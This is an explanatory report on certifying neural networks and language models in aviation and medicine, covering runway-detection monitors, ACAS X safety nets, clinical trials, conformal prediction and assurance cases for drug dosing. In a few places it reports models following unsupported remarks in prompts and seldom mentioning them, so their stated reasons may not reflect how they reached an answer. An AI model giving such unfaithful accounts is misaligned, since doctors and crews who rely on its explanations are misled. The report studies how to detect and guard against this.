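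They did not sort the features by eye. Their images came from four sources, two simulators and two collections of satellite pictures, and a feature that responds to runways should be active about equally often in all four. If $p_j^s$ is the share of image patches from source $s$ in which feature $j$ is active, the variation between sources is

$$\mathrm{CV}_j = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } p_j^s \text{ across sources}}{\text{mean of } p_j^s \text{ across sources}}$$

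A feature active in 9%, 10%, 10% and 11% of patches has a value of about 0.07. A feature active in 20%, 1%, 1% and 2% has a value of about 1.35 and probably reflects the look of the first source. The researchers classed the half of the features with the lowest values as content features. They then estimated how heavily the network's final step relied on each feature, and content features accounted for 82% of the total reliance.

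This figure is a poor measure of how well the network works. A second network, trained from scratch, scored 80%, although its median error was 3.2 pixels against 1.9 for the first. Valentin and colleagues say that errors above two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, so even the better network was close to that limit on a typical image. The sorting also depends on the choice of sources. If all four show clear skies, a feature that responds to clear skies will count as content. The researchers have not yet removed features one at a time to confirm what each one does.

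They also built a monitor that could run in flight and reject the network's answer when too few familiar features are active. Using only 34 features, it scored a random image with a runway higher than a random image without one 96% of the time. But in the images without a runway, all four runway corners lay outside the frame. The test therefore shows that the monitor can usually detect whether a runway is present, but it doesn't show whether the monitor can detect when the network is about to misplace a visible one.

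Valentin and colleagues present the monitor as a response to EASA's objectives on a system's "situation representation". EASA labels those objectives HF, for human factors, so it may mean a picture of the situation that the crew can share, rather than a pattern of activations. Still, a certifier can look at the image patches that activate a feature and judge whether they show a runway, which a test score doesn't let them do.

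### Checking every answer on a grid

Collision avoidance allows a much stronger argument. ACAS X, a new family of warning systems, chooses its instructions from a table that would need at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight computer may have 512 MB. Researchers have therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table. A network that gets one entry wrong could tell a pilot to turn towards the other aircraft.

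Early attempts to rule out such errors used formal verification, which means mathematically proving how the network behaves. The tool Reluplex proved ten safety properties of early collision-avoidance networks, but the computation grows exponentially with the size of the network. Christensen and colleagues cite a later comparison that found no tool was both complete and able to handle larger problems.

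With a safety net, the network does not have to be perfect. Engineers run the network on every point of a grid of possible encounters and compare its instruction with the one in the original table. Wherever the two differ, they store the correct instruction in a list of exceptions. In flight, the software checks the list first and uses the network only if the encounter is not there. Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems.

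| | Horizontal (turn left or right) | Vertical (climb or descend) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of the safety net | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |
| Plain table with one byte per instruction | 2.1 MiB | 35 MiB |

The combined system matches the table at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues argue that it meets LM-04, because no untested inputs remain on which the model could do worse, and that it also meets LM-10 and IMP-11. Even a poor network would qualify, but it would need a longer list.

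The last row of the table is calculated from the researchers' figures, and it weakens the case for using a network in this example. The safety net returns only the best instruction at the nearest grid point, and a plain table could do the same in less memory. The researchers compare their result with the 4 GiB needed for a much larger system. They estimate that better storage would shrink the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB, which is less than the plain table needs. They present the work as a demonstration of the method, not as a size estimate for the real system.

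The guarantee also covers only the points on the grid. The horizontal system uses 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced, and the software rounds a real bearing to the nearest value. Other researchers proved agreement across continuous regions for an earlier safety net, but only for a single time to closest approach and for fixed speeds. Neither approach shows that the original table is correct.

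### Why a language model is harder

Both studies benefit from a narrow task that engineers can describe completely. A language model that advises on diversions would not have this advantage.

| | Collision avoidance | Landing system | Language model advising on a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | Millions of grid points | Images of a runway on approach | Any text that fits in the prompt |
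| Output | One of five or nine instructions | Four positions | Text of any length |
| Correct answer | In the table for every grid point | Marked on each test image | Often a matter of judgement |
| What should matter | A few measured quantities | Runway edges and markings | Different facts in each case |

There are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Most are gibberish, but nobody knows how to group the sensible ones so that testing one prompt in a group covers the rest. A slight haze in a landing image should barely change a model's answer, but adding the word "not" to a prompt should reverse it. Removing a comma from a prompt should not change the answer, but sometimes it does.

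An exception list would not work either, because engineers would need to know the right answer to every possible question, which would make the model unnecessary. They could look for features that represent fuel, weather or runway length, but the relevant features change with each question. The landing network's final step is also simple enough, with about 1,500 weights, that engineers can calculate how much each feature counts. For a language model, that calculation would have to cover hundreds of tokens.

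A manufacturer could make the model's inputs and outputs much easier to test by narrowing the task, for example by having the crew choose from fixed questions and the model select one of four listed airports. But the narrower the task, the stronger the case for using a conventional program that engineers can trace.

### Where language models are already at work

Most current and planned uses keep the model away from the aircraft's controls. Airbus signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI in May 2026, and the first intended applications are documentation and pilot assistance (Aviation Week, *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*, 2026). *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025) proposes using language models to help engineers keep track of certification documents. Ryan describes AI systems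 shown at an EASA event in September that analyse safety reports, support certification engineers and help crews compare options in the cockpit. The maker of the cockpit system says that the pilot still decides and can trace the system's reasoning. If such a system displays a language model's own account of its reasoning, the claim that pilots can trace it needs a test of whether that account is faithful to how the model reached its output.

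Incident reports offer a way to give traceable reasons without relying on self-explanation. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, built a tool that suggests how accidents might happen, based on NASA's archive of confidential reports. In its more controlled version, a search algorithm picks a combination of causes and the language model only writes the story. The algorithm favours combinations whose parts have a precedent. For $p$ causes, it calculates

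$$\pi = \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{\delta_k}{\binom{p}{k}}$$

where $\delta_k$ is the number of groups of $k$ causes that have already occurred with the same outcome. If icing and a communication breakdown have each led to an emergency landing, but never together, the score is $2/2 + 0/1 = 1$ out of a possible 2. The score is a faithful reason for the choice of causes, because the algorithm actually used it. It does not account for details that the language model adds to the story.

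The evidence a developer needs depends on what happens when the model is wrong and on who would notice. EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but that it does need qualification if people rely on its output in safety work without such a check. The next table applies this principle and the software levels to four uses.

| Use | What could go wrong | What the developer would probably have to show |
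|---|---|---|
| Drafting a certification document | An engineer misses a false statement | That the engineer checks every statement against its source |
| Suggesting hazards from incident reports | The list omits a hazard, and the analyst does not think of it | How often the tool misses known hazards, or that analysts also search without it |
| Advising a crew on a diversion | The crew follows bad advice under time pressure | Assurance for the worst likely effect, and that crews can reject wrong advice in time |
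| Changing the route automatically | The aircraft follows a dangerous route before anyone reacts | Assurance at the highest levels, which no current method supplies for a language model alone |

Having a human check the output is not always enough. With the hazard tool, for example, an analyst can verify every listed scenario and still miss one that the tool left out. A language model could meet aviation's requirements in an office, where someone compares each statement with a source. It might also support a crew if the consequences of an error are limited, but it could not by itself perform a function whose failure would be catastrophic.

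There is very little direct evidence on whether language models explain their decisions faithfully in aviation. Mascia and colleagues measured whether the scenarios had the required format and resembled real reports, but not whether the model's reasons matched its computation. The landing and collision-avoidance networks give no reasons in words. *AviationLMM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from China Southern Airlines for a model that combines text, speech, images and sensor data, states that complete aviation systems with evidence tracing and auditable explanations "remain rare".

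The closest guide to how a model would treat a dispatcher's remark in a prompt about diverting a flight is the medical tests, in which models followed unsupported assertions of the same kind and seldom mentioned them. However, those tests used exam questions, and a crew's prompt would contain more numbers and fixed procedures, so the rates at which models follow and mention such remarks could be quite different in a cockpit.

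## What can support approval when the decision cannot be explained?

Aviation authorities are preparing to approve neural networks without an explanation of every output, if manufacturers supply other evidence and limit what the networks do. Researchers disagree about whether medicine should do the same. Some want developers to use only models that people can understand, at least for decisions that can seriously harm someone. Others would accept a model that nobody can understand if good tests show that it works.

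### Simple models or well-tested ones?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should stop building opaque models and explaining them afterwards. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and a user cannot tell which ones.

Rudin also argues that simple models don't have to be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. A model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, was about as accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more from models it could read, because they helped it find errors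 in the data.

Both examples used data with meaningful categories, such as age or the type of cable, and Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns such data. A language model may have to start from a rambling referral letter, which no set of three rules could interpret. But Rudin's argument still applies to parts of the job, such as calculating drug doses. Once the patient's weight and kidney function are known, a short program can calculate many doses, and a hospital that uses a language model instead loses a faithful explanation without gaining anything.

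*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications and finds no consensus on whether explainability is necessary. It identifies London as the best-known opponent of a general demand for explanations. London argues that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so careful testing is better evidence than a convincing mechanism. Doctors prescribe lithium and some antidepressants because trials have shown that they work, even though how they work is not fully understood. Other critics add that current explanation methods are unlikely to help anyone judge the output for an individual patient. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain can harm patients.

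One reply is that doctors who prescribe lithium know why they chose it for a patient, even if they do not know how it works, whereas doctors who follow an opaque model may not know why the model recommended a treatment. Trial results for AI may also carry over from one hospital to another less well than those for drugs. Blackman and Veerapen quote critics who describe a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a Thai hospital with poor lighting.

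Blackman and Veerapen respond that such failures come from the algorithm and its training data, and that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in that data whether or not the model explains its output. This is a fair answer for an eye-scan model with documented training images, but a much weaker one for a commercial language model, because the developer usually keeps most of the training data secret.

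Language models differ from drugs in two other ways. A drug is approved for a list of uses, whereas a language model will respond to almost any question. A drug also remains the same substance after its trial, while a model's developer may replace it within months. London's argument can therefore support approving a fixed version of a model for a defined task, but not approving the model in general.

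*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* calls the choice between explanations and trials a false dichotomy, because thorough evaluation is needed either way. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can make doctors working with AI more accurate. Both points are reasonable, but a developer who cannot provide a faithful explanation still needs other evidence, and each of the main substitutes can fail in a different way.

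### Trials that follow the patient

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), a simulated panel of experts decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, then revises its diagnosis as results arrive. On 304 very difficult cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while physicians scored 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

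These are large differences, but EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the study used simulated cases and did not measure treatment quality or patients' health. The study also compared the system with individual physicians rather than teams of specialists. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital but has not given a start date.

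A model that does well in simulations can still fail when ordinary people use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised experiment in which participants who used a language model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Neither tests of medical knowledge nor simulated patients predicted these failures.

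Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a trial that followed real patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians, to work with or without a language model that commented automatically as they wrote their notes. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days.

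| | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the model, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the model and only 24 saw one without it. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the model may have helped a little or not at all.

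The officers' notes did improve, in that experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the model. The researchers might have reported a clear success if they had measured only the notes. Officers' failure to act on good advice may partly explain why they did not. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. They judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28% of those cases.

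A trial like this comes closest to what London asks for, and it needs no explanation of the model's reasoning. But serious harm is so rare in primary care that Agweyu and colleagues would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences. They warn that their results do not show that the two ways of working are equally safe. The trial enrolled patients between April and July 2025, and AI companies had released newer models by the time the results appeared in June 2026.

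Researchers can get an answer without waiting for data on deaths by assessing whether care plans suit the patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic examined the same patients and assessed both plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests provided a further check. This design can catch a plan that reads well but does not fit the patient, which a review of the notes alone might miss.

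### Answers that software can check

Some answers come with enough evidence to check them completely. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A separate program checks every step of such a proof. Claude's explanation has no effect on whether the proof passes, so nobody needs to know why Claude chose those steps.

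A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. For one library, the proof rules out crashes from memory errors only in single-threaded test programs, and only for inputs up to a set size. A program that never crashes can still calculate the wrong result. Reviewers therefore have to focus on which property the software proved and whether it describes what users need.

Fewer answers can be proved correct in medicine, since nobody can write a proof that a patient has pneumonia. But software can check that a proposed dose is below the drug's maximum, that the units match and that the patient's record lists no allergy to the drug. If the maximum depends on the patient's weight, the software has to use the weight in the record and cannot check whether it is right.

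### A citation for every claim

When nobody can prove that an answer is correct, the model can at least cite a source for each statement. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026) describe an assistant they built for people applying drone safety rules. They divided EASA's rules by hand into entries, each linked to its article and pages. When a user asks a question, the software retrieves the most relevant entries and can log them. The language model must then answer only from those entries, cite them, and withhold an answer if they are not enough.

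Such a citation is a better record than a self-explanation because a reader can compare the answer with the passage. But it does not show that the passage determined the answer, which could have come from the model's training. This hardly matters to a drone operator who can read the rule.

Citations can also fail in less obvious ways. Immordino and colleagues note that many wrong or incomplete answers from such systems originate in the search. If the search misses an exception to a rule, the model may cite the rule accurately and still give the wrong advice. A model can also cite a real passage for a claim that the passage does not support. In Phan and colleagues' security reports, an average of 92% of claims were supported. If each claim independently had that chance of being supported, a report with eight claims would be fully supported only about half the time ($0.92^8 \approx 0.51$).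 Developers should therefore publish both the share of claims that are supported and the share of answers in which every claim is supported.

### Declining to answer

A model could also abstain, or decline to answer, when it is likely to be wrong. For this, the developer needs a calibrated measure of confidence, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Immordino and colleagues cite evidence that a model's own statements of how sure it is are often poorly related to its accuracy, and that the probabilities it assigns to its tokens are a better guide.

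Conformal prediction turns confidence scores into a guarantee about how often a list of possible answers contains the right one. Suppose an assistant assigns a probability to each of several doses. The developer first collects $n$ past cases for which experts know the correct dose, and gives each case the score

$$s_i = 1 - p_i(\text{correct dose})$$

A high score means that the assistant thought the correct dose unlikely. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

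$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold $q$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of failures and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 190th score. For a new patient, the assistant lists every dose whose probability is at least $1-q$. If new patients resemble the past cases, the list will contain the correct dose at least 95% of the time. The assistant can then propose a dose when the list has one entry and refer the case to a pharmacist when it has more or none.

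The guarantee does not depend on understanding the model, but it is easy to misread because it applies only to the average across all patients. Out of 1,000 patients, up to about 50 may get a list that omits the correct dose. If 600 of the lists contain a single dose, all 50 failures could be among them, and the assistant would then be wrong about 8% of the time when it appears most certain. The failure rate can also be much higher for one group of patients. If the list includes the correct dose for 98% of 900 patients with healthy kidneys and 68% of 100 patients with kidney disease, it still does so for 95% overall.

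The guarantee also no longer holds if the patients or the model change. Li and colleagues suggest a related method, conformal alignment, for certifying an aviation model's outputs. An airline would have the same problem on a new route or in an unusual season.

### Watching the system and limiting its job

Since no test before release covers every case, a hospital also has to monitor the system in use. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 consultations in which officers at the same 16 Kenyan clinics had used an earlier version of the tool. Physicians found that 99% of the model's responses followed local guidelines, yet 7.8% contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Of those 115 recommendations, 67 appeared at least partly in the officer's final notes. Six involved incorrect or unsafe doses.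 Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

The review shows why a hospital should not wait for injuries before it investigates. It also shows that monitoring takes a lot of work, because physicians had to read each record. Some of the errors involved local usage. For example, the model expanded "FGC", which the clinics use for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". A test on American exam questions would never reveal this mistake.

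Counting reported injuries is cheaper but slow. Suppose a hospital uses an assistant for 200 prescriptions a week and one in 1,000 leads to an injury. If an update doubles that rate, the hospital should expect four injuries in ten weeks instead of two. But even at the old rate, it would see four or more in about 14% of ten-week periods, so it could not be confident that the rate had changed. The count would also miss any injuries that nobody reported.

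Limiting what the system does makes the other evidence easier to collect. Immordino and colleagues restrict their assistant to one body of rules and do not let it make decisions. A hospital could similarly restrict a dosing assistant to adults and a short list of drugs. The software has to enforce these limits by refusing a child's details, because a tired doctor may enter them despite the instructions.

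### An assurance case for a drug dose

A regulator who receives trial results, citation scores and monitoring plans must still judge whether together they are enough for approval. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, warns that evidence of one property, such as accuracy, cannot replace evidence of another, such as faithfulness or benefit to patients. An assurance case sets out what each piece of evidence is meant to show. Engineers usually call it a safety case when it concerns safety.

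*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the assistant never proposes more than the maximum dose". Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Developers divide a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence.

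In 2020, Ward and Habli published a reusable pattern for the part of an assurance case that deals with interpretability. It requires the developer to argue that the system uses the right method of interpretation, in the right format, for a particular audience, setting and time. A general claim that the system is "explainable" is not enough, because doctors and flight crews need different explanations from those that investigators need later.

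Suppose the woman in the pneumonia case needs an invented antibiotic. Its label gives 500 mg twice a day, or 250 mg if her creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 ml per minute. She is 70 and weighs 60 kg, and her latest blood creatinine is 1.8 mg/dl. A standard estimate for women is

$$\frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight} \times 0.85}{72 \times \text{creatinine}} = \frac{70 \times 60 \times 0.85}{72 \times 1.8} \approx 28$$

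so she should get 250 mg. An older result of 1.2 mg/dl would give a clearance of about 41, and an assistant that used it would propose twice the correct dose while citing a genuine passage from the label.

In a sensible design, the language model finds the label passage and the three values, and an ordinary program calculates the dose. The main claim is that, for adults on two named wards, doctors make harmful dosing errors no more often with the assistant than without it. The argument for this is that a proposed dose will be right if the rule, the values and the calculation are right, and that doctors will catch enough of the remaining errors. The table breaks this argument into narrower claims.

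| Claim | Evidence | What the model's self-explanation adds | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label passage is genuine, current and relevant | Software compares the quotation with the approved label, and pharmacists check its relevance on test cases | Nothing | Repeat the test cases |
| The values are the right ones for this patient | Pharmacists check a large sample of records, including some with conflicting results | It can point to the entry used, but cannot show that a later one does not exist | Repeat in full |
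| The dose follows from the label and the values | Tests of the calculating program, traced to its requirements | Nothing | Keep the evidence if the program is unchanged |
| Irrelevant remarks do not change the proposal | Repeated runs with and without remarks such as a colleague's suggested dose | Nothing, because models often omit such influences | Repeat in full |
| The assistant refuses cases outside its limits | Tests with children, missing results and unlisted drugs | Nothing | Repeat wherever the model has to recognise the case |
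| Doctors can check the grounds before they sign | Timed tests on a busy ward | Direct support, if it links each value to a dated entry | Repeat if the wording or links change |
| Doctors reject wrong proposals | An experiment with planted errors | It may help or mislead, so the experiment must include it | Repeat if the model makes new kinds of error |
| Harmful errors are no more common than before | A trial, followed by monitoring | Nothing | Start a new count and review whether the trial still applies |

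The self-explanation directly supports only the claim that doctors can check the grounds. The case does not include or need the claim that the model's stated reasons are faithful. The program's calculation faithfully shows how the assistant got from the values to the dose. How the model chose those values remains unexplained, but a doctor can check the date of the creatinine result.

If the language model chose the dose itself, the developer would lose the evidence from the calculating program. An explanation from the model, such as that it reduced the dose because of poor kidney function, might not reflect how it chose the dose, and no current test could settle this for every patient. The developer could still seek approval, but would have to rely much more on trials and on doctors' ability to check the dose themselves.

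An assurance case can also look complete when it is not. This one omits interactions with the patient's other drugs, so every claim in the table could be true and the dose could still be dangerous. The main claim compares the assistant with current practice. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often compare AI with existing human or automated systems that nobody has formally certified. If the hospital has never measured its own dosing errors, it has no baseline to support the main claim.

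### When the supplier changes the model

Conventional safety cases rely on the assumption that the approved system stays the same until the next planned change. Lee and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when a product depends on another company's language model, because that company may update the model without notice. A hospital using the product would then have a safety case for a system it no longer uses.

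The simplest protection is a contract that keeps the model at one version and requires notice before it changes. A hospital can also run an open model on its own computers, where nobody else can replace the weights. Both options delay a change of version, but an old version may still have faults that have been corrected in a newer one, and a supplier will eventually stop offering it.

A better average score does not show that an update is safe. Suppose the old and new versions each choose a wrong value in 20 of 10,000 test records, but share only 5 of those errors. The new version has corrected 15 mistakes and introduced 15 others. If the old errors were mostly rounded body weights and the new ones are outdated creatinine results, the update has made the assistant more dangerous even though its error rate is unchanged. Pharmacists should therefore review every record on which the two versions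 disagree. The developer can extend this comparison to current patients by running the new version without showing its proposals to doctors.

Whether the original trial still supports approval after an update depends on how much of the system the update can affect. In the dosing assistant, the model only selects a passage and three values, and pharmacists can retest both tasks within weeks. If the new version does at least as well and makes no new kinds of error, it is reasonable to keep relying on the trial. For an assistant that gives open-ended advice, nobody can list all the ways an update might change its answers, so the case for approving the new version without another trial would be much weaker.
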